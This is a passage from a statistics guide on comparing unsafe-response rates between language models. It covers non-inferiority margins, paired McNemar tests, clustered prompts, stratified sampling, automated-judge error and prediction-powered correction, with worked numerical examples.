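Low fragility indexes are common in medicine. *The fragility index*, a study of 123 head and neck cancer trials, found a median of 2. In 58% of the trials, the index was no larger than the number of patients the researchers lost track of, so the missing outcomes could have decided whether the result was significant. Matics, Khan and colleagues (2017), in *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials*, found a median of 7 in 17 trials from leading journals, all with significant results.

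Critics object that people read too much into the fragility index. According to *Reply* (2018), a short response to comments on the use of the index, Carter and colleagues simulated 60,000 clinical trials and found that a higher index did not indicate a stronger effect. The same is true of safety labels. If 200 of 2,000 responses from one model were unsafe and 160 of 2,000 from another, the difference would be only 2 percentage points, but the fragility index would be 4.

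The index also depends on the choice of test. With the ordinary normal approximation, the running example's p-value is still about 0.04 after one changed label, and it takes two to move it above 0.05. Any result with a p-value just under 0.05 is a few labels away from the threshold, so the index adds little to the p-value and the sample size. It is useful as a warning against treating 0.05 as a sharp cutoff. One changed label moves the estimate only from 7 points to 6.5, which should not change anyone's view of the two models.

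### "No significant difference" is not equal safety

Developers often want to show that a new model is no worse than the old one, perhaps because it is cheaper or faster. Finding no significant difference in a small comparison does not show that safety is unchanged, because the fewer responses annotators label, the more likely this result is. A developer who labelled ten responses per model would almost never find a significant difference.

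Suppose the old model and a cheaper replacement each give 30 unsafe responses out of 200. The estimated difference is zero, but Newcombe's 95% interval runs from −7.1 to +7.1 percentage points. If the old model's true rate is 15%, the replacement's could be 22%, which is nearly 50% higher.

Trial statisticians handle this with a non-inferiority comparison. The researcher assumes that the new treatment is unacceptably worse and has to rule this out, whereas in an ordinary comparison the researcher assumes that the two treatments are equal and looks for evidence against it. The non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that would still be acceptable.

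For safety rates, we calculate the increase in the unsafe rate (new minus old) and its 95% interval. The new model is non-inferior if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. This is a one-sided test with a 2.5% risk of wrongly accepting a model whose true increase equals the margin. The two models with 30 unsafe responses each would fail with a margin of 3 points, because the upper end is 7.1 points. The original running example would pass with any margin, because its whole interval is below zero.

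An equivalence comparison is stricter because it requires the whole confidence interval to lie between a worsening and an improvement of the same size. Drug regulators use it for copies of biological medicines, which should perform neither worse nor better than the original. A developer rarely needs it to approve a release, since better safety is no reason to block one. It would suit a claim that two versions of a model behave alike.

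If both models have a true unsafe rate of 15%, showing non-inferiority with 80% power takes about 800 labels per model for a margin of 5 points, 2,200 for 3 points and 5,000 for 2 points. Showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 1,070, because the study must rule out a 5-point difference in both directions. Fewer labels are needed if the new model is actually safer. If its true rate is 13% and the old model's is 15%, about 755 labels per model are enough for the 3-point margin, but a developer who plans on that improvement and is wrong will have far too few labels.

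### Who decides the margin?

Drug regulators have considered this question for longer than AI developers have. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), concerns evidence that a drug is effective, but a draft from the European Medicines Agency, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), explicitly covers safety. The draft defines showing non-inferior safety as showing that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. It says the margin should be based on a clinical judgement about what increase is acceptable.

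A formula cannot supply that judgement. The agency's earlier *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* requires a justification on both clinical and statistical grounds and says that no rule covers every situation. The draft adds several restrictions that carry over well to language models:

- The researcher must fix the margin in advance, because it is hard to prove afterwards that the data did not influence it.
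- The margin should be smaller than the difference a researcher would hope to detect in an ordinary comparison.
- If a study of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant worsening, the researcher should admit this instead of choosing a margin that the study can meet.
- Expected advantages elsewhere, such as convenience, do not justify a wider margin at the planning stage.

The third restriction is the hardest for a developer with a budget of 200 labels per model. If both models have a true rate of 15%, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 10 points, and few people would accept an increase from 15% to 25%. The right margin also depends on the starting rate and the kind of harm. A margin of three points might be tolerable for mildly rude answers at a starting rate of 15%, but at a starting rate of 1% it would allow unsafe responses to quadruple.

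Margins can also accumulate. If a developer compares each release only with the one before and allows the safety rate to worsen by 3 points each time, the rate could worsen by 15 points over five releases without any release failing the comparison. Comparing every release with one fixed reference model prevents this.

The EMA draft uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Poor data can reduce this ability, which makes success harder in an ordinary comparison but easier in a non-inferiority comparison, because the two treatments look more alike than they are. A developer who chose easy prompts, or whose annotators missed most of the harm, would get two low and similar unsafe rates from models that differ a lot. Including a third model that is known to be less safe helps reveal this problem. If the annotators' labels do not separate it from the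 other two, the similar rates of those two are weak evidence that they are similarly safe.

For the same reason, the EMA draft says that researchers should rarely claim non-inferiority after failing to show an improvement. They would have to choose the margin after seeing the results, and they may not have designed the study to detect a worsening.

### A trial with nine successes

A recent trial on AI and biological risk illustrates most of these difficulties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. The trial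 counts laboratory successes rather than labelled responses, so its rates are not safety rates, but the same statistics apply when comparing two proportions.

In the language-model group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Newcombe's 95% confidence interval for the effect of language models runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9, which would roughly double the internet group's completion rate. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless, and a biosecurity official could not use it to rule out a rise of 5 points.

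The trial was large enough for the effect its planners expected. They assumed completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, based on pilot simulations. At those rates, about 75 participants per group would give 90% power in a one-sided test. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and Hong and colleagues say the trial was underpowered. They calculate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, given the internet group's actual completion rate. This calculation is legitimate, unlike "achieved power", because it uses the observed baseline rate but not the observed effect.

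The planned effect was a rise of 21.6 percentage points, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted a rise of 15 points, from 12% to 27%. Both lie well outside the trial's interval for the difference in completion rates. However, both are compatible with the interval for the ratio of the two rates, which Hong and colleagues give as 0.24 to 2.62. The planned effect was a ratio of 2.1 and the forecast a ratio of 2.25. The models clearly did not add 15 successes per 100 novices under these conditions, but they could still have more than doubled a small chance of success.

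Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a post hoc Bayesian model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with none. By the sample-size formula above, a study would need about 320 participants per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power, more than four times as many as took part.

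## What if both models answer the same or related prompts?

The calculations so far treat the two sets of 200 responses as separate samples. In practice, developers often send the same prompts to both models, so each response from the old model has a counterpart from the new one. This is a paired comparison. Suppose the running example used a single set of 200 prompts, with these results:

| | New model unsafe | New model safe | Total |
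|---|---|---|---|
| Old model unsafe | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Old model safe | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The unsafe rates are still 15% and 8%, but we now know how many failures the two models share. Both models gave unsafe responses to 10 prompts, the old model alone to another 20, and the new model alone to another 6.

### McNemar's test

A prompt on which both models received the same label adds equally to both rates, so it cancels when we subtract one rate from the other. The whole difference comes from the 26 prompts on which the labels differ, called discordant pairs, and equals (20 − 6)/200, or 7 percentage points.

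If the models were equally safe, a discordant prompt would be as likely to count against one as against the other. The 26 discordant prompts would then behave like 26 tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of 6 heads or fewer is 0.0047. The exact version of McNemar's test doubles this to give a two-sided p-value of 0.009. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gave 0.041.

The exact version is conservative, like Fisher's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, and it averaged 2% instead of the intended 5%. They advise against reporting the exact version and prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. Here it gives a p-value of 0.006. The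 choice matters more when the p-value is near 0.05. In a study of 161 myeloma patients, 16 gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost one, which gives 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p.

The exact and mid-p values depend only on how the discordant prompts split. A split of 20 to 6 among 2,000 prompts would give the same p-values, although the difference would be only 0.7 points. The interval does take the total into account. If *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts and *n* is the number of prompts, the standard error of the difference is

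√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

In the example, the standard error is √(26 − 0.98)/200, or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval is 2.1 to 11.9 points, compared with 0.8 to 13.2 for the unpaired interval. Separate samples would need about 320 labels per model to be as precise, about 120 more than with pairing. Pairing also raises the power to detect a true difference of this size from 60% to 80%, if the overlap is as large as it is here.

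This formula applies Wald's method to the differences, and it has the same weakness when few prompts are discordant, as Bowyer and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Newcombe also published a paired version of his interval, which here runs from about 2.0 to 12.3.

### When pairing gains little

Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about 2.4 prompts by chance (15% × 8% × 200), and the paired interval would be almost the same as the unpaired one. In the example, both fail on 10 prompts, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.39 between the two sets of labels. If the old model also failed on all 16 prompts that the new model failed on, the interval would shrink to 3.5 to 10.5 points.

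The two models can also share fewer failures than chance would produce. This might happen if a developer trains the new model on the old one's failures and it then fails on different prompts. If the models shared no failures, the paired interval would be 0.4 to 13.6, slightly wider than the unpaired one, but it would still be the right one to report.

Randomness in the responses also weakens the correlation. If both models answer a borderline prompt unsafely about half the time, their labels on that prompt will often differ by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on automated tests of skills such as coding and mathematics. On most tests, the variance of a paired difference was about the same as that of one model's score, so pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference. The reduction in the running example is 38%. Safety labels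 may behave differently from test scores, but pairing requires only keeping track of which prompt produced which response.

### Related prompts within one sample

Pairing exploits a similarity between the two models' labels. Similarity among the labels of a single model has the opposite effect, because each new label then adds less information. It arises when a developer

- writes one scenario and turns it into five prompts by changing names and details,
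- labels several turns of one conversation, where a model that has started to help with a harmful request may well continue, or
- collects several responses to the same prompt.

Each such group is a cluster. (Labels from the same annotator can also resemble one another.) The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the labels' total variance that comes from differences between clusters. At an ICC of 0, two responses from one scenario are no more alike than two from different scenarios. At 1, every response in a scenario gets the same label, so labelling more than one adds no information.

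The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* gives the usual formula, where *m* is the average number of responses per cluster:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Suppose each model's 200 responses come from its own 40 scenarios, with 5 prompts per scenario and an ICC of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Each model's 200 labels then give about as much information as 111 independent ones (200/1.8), and the standard error of the difference rises from 3.2 to 4.3 points. The 95% interval becomes −1.3 to 15.3 points, so the difference is no longer significant. An ICC of only 0.07 would bring the lower bound to zero.

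*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs in trials between 0 and 0.20, but tests of language models can exceed this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. That implies an ICC of about 0.28. The standard error tripled on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. These results are for accuracy scores. Prompts from one template could be more or less alike than questions about one passage, so a developer should estimate the ICC of safety labels from earlier evaluations.

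Collecting more responses per scenario helps less than adding scenarios. With an ICC of 0.2, doubling the responses per scenario from 5 to 10 raises the effective sample from 111 to 143 per model, whereas doubling the scenarios from 40 to 80 raises it to 222 with the same number of labels. At that ICC, 40 scenarios cannot provide more information than 200 independent labels per model, however many responses the developer collects.

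Treating related observations as independent can make a difference look statistically significant when it isn't, even in a large sample. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 22,473 patients in 38 hospitals. Patients received the recommended care 77.3% of the time in one group of hospitals and 75.3% in the other. The p-value was 0.56, but it would have been below 0.001 if the analysis had treated the patients as independent.

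### Standard errors that allow for clusters

The design effect is most useful for planning. Once the labels are collected, a developer can estimate the effect of clustering directly from the data.

A cluster-robust standard error starts with each label's deviation from the model's overall rate, adds up the deviations within each cluster, and then squares each sum. For example, if the new model's overall unsafe rate is 8% and 3 of its 5 responses in a scenario are unsafe, the deviations are 0.92 for each unsafe response and −0.08 for each safe one. They sum to 2.6, which contributes about 6.8 to the variance calculation when squared. Squaring the five deviations separately would contribute only about 2.6. When unsafe responses are concentrated in a few scenarios, these larger contributions increase the standard error.

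The cluster bootstrap gives a similar answer by resampling. A computer draws 40 scenarios at random from each model's 40, with repeats allowed, keeps all five labels from each, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to paraphrased questions, resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

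A mixed model is a regression in which each scenario has its own random shift towards safe or unsafe responses. It estimates the size of these shifts together with the difference between the models being compared. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a mixed model reproduces the paired and clustered calculations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* when there are two models, and that it extends to any number of models. For yes-or-no labels, the usual version estimates an odds ratio within a scenario. Billot and colleagues point out that this differs from the odds ratio in the whole population, so a developer who wants a risk difference has to convert the result.

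### The trouble with few clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both estimate the variation between scenarios from the scenarios in the sample. With only six scenarios, the resulting standard error is usually too small and varies a lot from one study to the next, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not correct for this. The bootstrap resamples the same six scenarios, so it cannot account for how different a seventh might have been. If unsafe responses are rare, the problem can arise even with 40 scenarios, because a handful of them may supply all the unsafe responses.

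In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016) simulated trials of a treatment with no effect. With six clusters in total, a method based on robust standard errors falsely detected an effect 18.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Mixed models did better, at about 8.5%, but they also assume many clusters. Even with 70 clusters, both methods had error rates slightly above 5%. The simulated outcomes were continuous measurements, so the exact figures may not carry over to safety labels.

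Corrections for small samples brought the rate below 5.2% in every case, and so did a much simpler method, in which the developer calculates the unsafe rate in each scenario and compares the two sets of rates with an ordinary t-test. The t-test uses a larger multiplier when there are few clusters. The multiplier is 2.78 with three scenarios per model and 1.99 with 40, and with 40 the interval in the worked case becomes −1.5 to 15.5. Kahan and colleagues recommend a correction or this simpler analysis when there are fewer than about 40 clusters. In their review of published trials, 50 of 99 had fewer than 40 clusters and reported neither a correction nor the simpler analysis.

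### Pairing and clustering together

When both models answer the same prompts and the prompts are related, as is often the case, the developer should calculate the difference for each prompt (1 if only the old model was unsafe, −1 if only the new one was, 0 otherwise) and apply one of the cluster methods to these differences. Scenarios that are hard for both models no longer matter much, because their difficulty cancels out when the results are subtracted. The remaining concern is whether the improvement is concentrated in a few scenarios.

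The 200 prompts in the paired table might have come from 40 scenarios with 5 prompts each. If the 26 discordant prompts all came from different scenarios, the cluster-robust interval would be 2.5 to 11.5 points, close to the ordinary paired interval. If the 20 prompts on which only the old model failed were instead all the prompts from four scenarios, with the other 6 discordant prompts scattered, the interval would be −2.9 to 16.9 points. McNemar's p-value would be 0.009 in both cases because the test treats the 26 prompts as independent. In the second case, the developer has evidence of improvement in only four scenarios, perhaps because the new model's training covered them.

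### Ten responses to each prompt

With 200 labels per model, a developer could label one response to each of 200 prompts, or ten responses to each of 20. The ten responses to a prompt form a cluster, probably with a high intraclass correlation (ICC), because a model handles most prompts the same way nearly every time. If the ICC is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, and the 200 labels give about as much information as 31 independent ones. The 95% interval for the old model's unsafe rate would run from roughly 2.5% to 27.5%, compared with 10% to 20% for 200 separate prompts.

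The ten responses do show whether failures are concentrated on certain prompts, which single responses cannot. With one response per prompt, a model that always fails on 15% of prompts looks the same as a model that fails 15% of the time on every prompt. With ten, at least one response would be unsafe on 15% of prompts for the first model and on 80% for the second. Repeated responses also suit a fixed list, such as 20 known attacks that the developer wants to block. The interval then excludes the uncertainty from choosing prompts, so for the old model it narrows to about 12% to 18%.

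For estimating an overall unsafe rate, one response per prompt is the best use of a labelling budget, provided the developer has enough suitable prompts. When people assign the labels, a second response to an old prompt costs as much as a first response to a new one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case in which the success probability varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, while spending the same effort on twice as many questions would cut it by half. Advice from automated testing can mislead here because computers score answers almost for free. Wang found that, once pairing has removed most of the effect of prompt difficulty, most of the remaining variation is typically between runs, so averaging over many answers helps a lot. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest significant difference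 between two typical models was about 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with pairing and 2 to 4 with both.

### How often does a safety label change between runs?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. An automated judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs.

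Some of these label changes come from using three labels and mixing temperatures. With two labels, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 25% to 18% if partial help counted as unsafe, and to 11% if it counted as safe. With three labels and a fixed temperature, 5% to 12% of requests changed label within five runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. The judge also caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge labeled the responses inconsistently for 9 of those requests.

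These shares count a request if any run differs from the others, so they grow with the number of runs and overstate how often a second run would disagree with the first. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is insufficient and recommends at least three responses per prompt. This is sound advice for deciding whether a model is safe on a particular prompt. It is less persuasive for estimating an unsafe rate over 200 prompts, because random changes from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe largely cancel, and the ordinary standard error already allows for the rest. Larsen acknowledges that larger models may be more or less stable than these four.

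Setting the temperature to 0 would make the labels steadier, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against doing this merely to reduce noise. A model that responds unsafely to a prompt 30% of the time at its normal temperature might never do so at temperature 0, so the developer could measure a different safety rate from the one users experience.

A better precaution is to run the old model twice on the same prompts and compare the two runs, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does in its null test. If 10% of labels change between runs, about 20 of 200 prompts will be discordant. Even though the model hasn't changed, its two unsafe rates will typically differ by one or two percentage points, and occasionally by more than 4.

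## Which responses should people label?

The standard errors in the running example assume that each model's 200 labelled responses are a random sample of the responses the developer cares about, which survey statisticians call the target population. Most of that population usually doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to sample from an existing list, called the sampling frame, such as last month's logged conversations. A frame usually omits part of the population. For example, the logs may exclude business customers whose contracts forbid storing their conversations. If those customers ask for different things, even careful sampling from the logs will not reveal the difference.

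In a probability sample, every response in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. The simplest method is to number the responses and have a computer pick 200 numbers at random. The first 200 responses on a Monday morning are not a probability sample, and neither are 200 responses that users reported, because the other responses' chances of selection are unknown. When the chances are known, the developer can calculate how many unlabelled responses each labelled one represents.

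A new model has no user logs yet, but the developer can send it the prompts that users sent to the old model, which also gives a paired comparison. In long conversations, though, the later prompts are reactions to the old model's answers. If the old model refused a request and the user rephrased it, the new model receives the rephrased version even if it would have answered the original. Sending a random share of live traffic to each model avoids this problem but exposes users to a model whose safety is still in question.

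### Ordinary traffic or difficult prompts

If the 200 prompts came from ordinary traffic, the developer could say that the new model gives about 7 fewer unsafe responses per 100 and multiply that rate by the volume of traffic to estimate how many unsafe responses it avoids. If a safety team wrote the prompts to be difficult, the 7-point difference applies only to those prompts. The difference in ordinary use might be a hundredth as large, and it could even be reversed if the new model resists attacks better but handles everyday medical questions worse.

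Difficult prompts are still worth testing, because comparing the rates of rare harms in ordinary traffic can take tens of thousands of labels. Attackers also choose their prompts, so a model's average behaviour poorly predicts how it responds to theirs.

The way a team finds its difficult prompts can favour one model. Suppose the team collects 200 prompts that drew an unsafe response from the old model, and that the old model would respond unsafely to about 60% of them if run again. Its recorded unsafe rate on this set is 100% because the prompts were chosen for their unsafe responses. An identical copy would score about 60%, an apparent improvement of 40 points. Comparing against new responses from the old model removes this error, but the set still concentrates on the old model's weak points and contains few of the new model's. A set of prompts written without looking at either model's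 responses is fairer.

### Stratified sampling

A developer can concentrate labels on suspicious responses and still estimate the unsafe rate in ordinary traffic. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the frame into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the stratum's share of the frame. Suppose an automated judge reads all the traffic and flags 5% of it. Annotators label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, and find 60 and 1 unsafe. The weighted rate is

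0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1% = 3.00% + 0.95% = 3.95%

Without weights, the rate would be 61/200, or 30.5%. That figure mostly reflects the developer's decision to take half the sample from the flagged responses.

The standard error combines the two strata, with each weight squared:

√(0.05² × 0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.95² × 0.01 × 0.99/100) = 0.98 points

About 94% of the variance comes from the unflagged stratum, where annotators found a single unsafe response. The estimate would be 3.0% if they had found none and 4.9% if they had found two. The Wald interval, 2.0% to 5.9%, is unreliable when the count is this low. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two strata as in Newcombe's method gives 3.0% to 8.2%.

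The best way to divide the labels is Neyman allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its share of the frame multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. This product is 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.024 for flagged responses and 0.95 × 0.099 = 0.095 for unflagged ones, so only about a fifth of the labels should go to flagged responses.

| How the developer divides 200 labels | Standard error |
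|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no strata | 1.38 points |
| 10 flagged, 190 unflagged (same shares as the traffic) | 1.03 points |
| 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 0.98 points |
| 41 flagged, 159 unflagged (Neyman) | 0.84 points |

Even the equal split is about as precise as a simple random sample of 400. The Neyman split depends on the unflagged unsafe rate, which the developer has to guess beforehand. The best number of flagged responses to label would be 73 if that rate were 0.2% and 26 if it were 3%.

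When there is too much traffic for the judge to label every response, it can label a random sample of, say, 5,000. The developer then draws the flagged and unflagged responses for annotators from that sample. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. The 5% is then an estimate too, but with 5,000 responses, estimating it raises the standard error only from 0.98 to 0.99 points.

With the equal split, each unflagged label represents 19 times as many responses as a flagged one. These unequal weights help when estimating the unsafe rate, because the strata differ so much. But if the developer also uses the 200 labelled responses to estimate how often the model makes factual mistakes, and those mistakes are unrelated to the flag, the weights make that estimate less precise. Leslie Kish's approximation for the resulting design effect is *n* × (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)². Here it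 is 1.81, so the 200 responses are only as precise as a simple random sample of about 110.

### When people check only what the judge flags

Some developers save money by asking annotators to check only the flagged responses. In the example, this would give an unsafe rate of 3.0% and miss about a quarter of the unsafe responses, because it assumes that every unflagged response is safe.

Labelling only flagged responses can make one model look safer than another even if both have the same unsafe rate. Suppose the rate is 4% for each, and the judge flags 75% of the old model's unsafe responses but only 50% of the new model's, which describe the same harmful steps more politely. Annotators who check the flagged responses would confirm rates of 3% and 2%. The new model's unsafe rate would appear to be a third lower, when the judge had only missed more of its unsafe responses. Labelling a sample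 of each model's unflagged responses as well, and weighting the flagged and unflagged results by their shares of that model's responses, would give estimates that average 4% for both models.

### Which way do judges err?

Recent papers on safety training give some idea of how often judges miss harmful responses. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether models' responses were harmful. To check the judge, two of them labelled 100 responses it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe, without seeing its labels or which model had written each response. Their final labels matched the judge's on 93% of responses. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were unsafe responses that the judge had called safe.

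Published unsafe rates may be too low by more than Kumar and colleagues conclude, because their 200 responses are a stratified sample and need to be weighted. People labeled as unsafe 99% of the responses the judge called unsafe and 13% of those it called safe. For a model with a judged unsafe rate of 5%, the weighted estimate would be 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 13%, or about 17%. That is probably too high for the safest models, since the sample also included models with no safety training, for which the judge probably missed more unsafe responses. Even so, 93% agreement is compatible with a large error in a low rate.

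They also argue that the judge's errors make their improvement look smaller than it is. That would be true if the judge missed the same fraction of each model's unsafe responses. For example, if it missed a third, judged rates of 20% and 5% would correspond to true rates of 30% and 7.5%, and the difference would grow from 15 to 22.5 points. But if 13% of each model's responses judged safe were actually unsafe, the true rates would be about 30% and 17%, and the difference would shrink to 13 points. Counting the judge's errors separately for each model would settle whether the true difference is larger or smaller than the judged one.

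Other judges err in the opposite direction, calling too many responses unsafe. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three of the paper's authors labelled 76 responses that GPT-4o had judged safe and 76 it had judged unsafe. They overturned far more of the unsafe verdicts. GLIDE's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a statistics library, uses R-Judge, a set of 568 records of AI agents at work that experts labelled safe or unsafe. The experts called 52.5% of the records unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 65.5% unsafe. The table gives the errors within each kind of verdict; the R-Judge figures are calculated from the published rates and correlation.

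| Source | Judge | Judged safe, but people said unsafe | Judged unsafe, but people said safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Hashemzadeh and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0 to 3 of 76, depending on the annotator | 5 to 15 of 76 |
| GLIDE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 12% | about 26% |

The judges, instructions and responses all differed, so readers cannot use the table to rank the judges. But it shows that a developer cannot assume a judge will err on the side of caution.

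Agreement figures also depend on which responses people check. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one annotator agreed with the automated labels on 93 of 100 responses drawn at random from 10,500. Agreement was 60% on 25 responses from categories where the automated judge had to separate safe answers from failures to understand the prompt. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, individual human labels matched a language model's labels 88.1% of the time on simple starting queries, but 72.6% of the time on responses designed to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

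Perfect agreement with a human annotator can be weak evidence of a judge's accuracy if the sample includes few of its negative decisions. *APEX-Harm* (2026), which tests AI agents in shared workspaces, reports that its safety judge agreed with a human annotator on all 20 cases. But the judge made only two negative decisions in the eligible records, so at least 18 of the 20 cases were positive. A judge that was wrong about half of its negative decisions would still get both right a quarter of the time.

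### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

A judge can label 5,000 responses per model for less than people charge to label 200, but the narrow interval that results can mislead. For two models with unsafe rates near 10%, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points. If the judge's slight leniency towards one model created a false difference of 2 points, the p-value would be about 0.001. Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests on raw judge scores. In his simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was often highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". With yes-or-no labels, high agreement did not entirely remove the risk.

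Survey statisticians have an old remedy called the difference estimator. Annotators label a random sample of *n* responses, and the judge labels those and a much larger sample of *N*. With unsafe coded as 1 and safe as 0, the estimate is

(judge's unsafe rate on the *N* responses) + (average of human label minus judge label on the *n* responses)

The second term estimates how far the judge's rate is from the rate people would give. If the judge labels 12% of the large sample unsafe, and people label 3 percentage points more of the small sample unsafe than the judge does, the corrected rate is 15%. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to many other statistics and called it prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to ranked lists of documents. The paper corrects for the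 judges' bias, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges.

If the two samples are separate, the variance of the estimate is

*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*N* + *v*/*n*

where *p*ⱼ is the judge's unsafe rate and *v* is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences. Suppose the running example has 200 human labels and 5,000 judge labels per model. People and the judge disagree on 6% of responses, and the errors balance, so the judge misses as many unsafe responses as it wrongly flags. Each difference is then 1 or −1 for 6% of responses and 0 for the rest, which makes *v* equal to 0.06. The variances are

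- old model: 0.1275/5,000 + 0.06/200 = 0.000326
- new model: 0.0736/5,000 + 0.06/200 = 0.000315

The square root of their sum is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval extends 5.0 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 6.2 points using human labels alone. If the estimate is still 7 points, the interval runs from 2.0 to 12.0. About 314 human labels per model would give the same precision without a judge. Adding judge labels beyond 5,000 would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the 5.0 points to 4.8, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

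Most of the gain is in the old model's interval, which shrinks from 4.9 to 3.5 points on either side. The new model's shrinks only from 3.8 to 3.5. Disagreement on 6% of responses matters much more when 8% of responses are unsafe than when 15% are. If a model's true rate were 5%, the correction would widen the interval from 3.0 to 3.4 points.

A later version called PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight, λ:

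(human unsafe rate on *n*) + λ × (judge's rate on *N* − judge's rate on *n*)

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's labels. The best values here are about 0.74 for the old model and 0.57 for the new one, which reduce the 5.0 points to 4.5. With the best λ and a very large *N*, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between human and judge labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example it is 0.58 for the old model and 0.35 for the new one, although the judge's labels differ from human labels equally often for both.

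The developer has to estimate λ and *v* from the human labels, which is difficult when there are few labels. If people and the judge happened to agree on every response in a sample of 30, the estimated *v* would be zero and the interval would be far too narrow. Arawjo's software does not calculate results with fewer than 15 human labels, but measuring rare harms takes many more.

### How much does the correction save?

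GLIDE tested these methods on R-Judge by hiding all but 100 of the expert labels, estimating the unsafe rate, and repeating this 1,000 times. Intervals from the judge's labels alone fell far short of their stated coverage, but the corrected intervals reached it. The most precise method gave as much information as 157 human labels. It divided the records by field of application, such as finance or programming, and used Neyman allocation. R-Judge is a favourable case because about half its records are unsafe. On traffic with few unsafe responses, the gain would be much smaller at the same rate of disagreement between the judge and the experts.

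Developers can often gain more by sending annotators the responses about which the judge is least certain. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call this confidence-driven inference. The judge states how confident it is in each label, and a computer uses this to set each response's probability of going to an annotator, π. For a rate, the estimate is the average over all responses of

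λ × judge label + (human label − λ × judge label)/π

where the second part is included only for responses that people labelled. Dividing by π makes up for the unequal chances of selection. A response with a 10% chance counts ten times, because it stands for about nine similar ones that nobody labelled.

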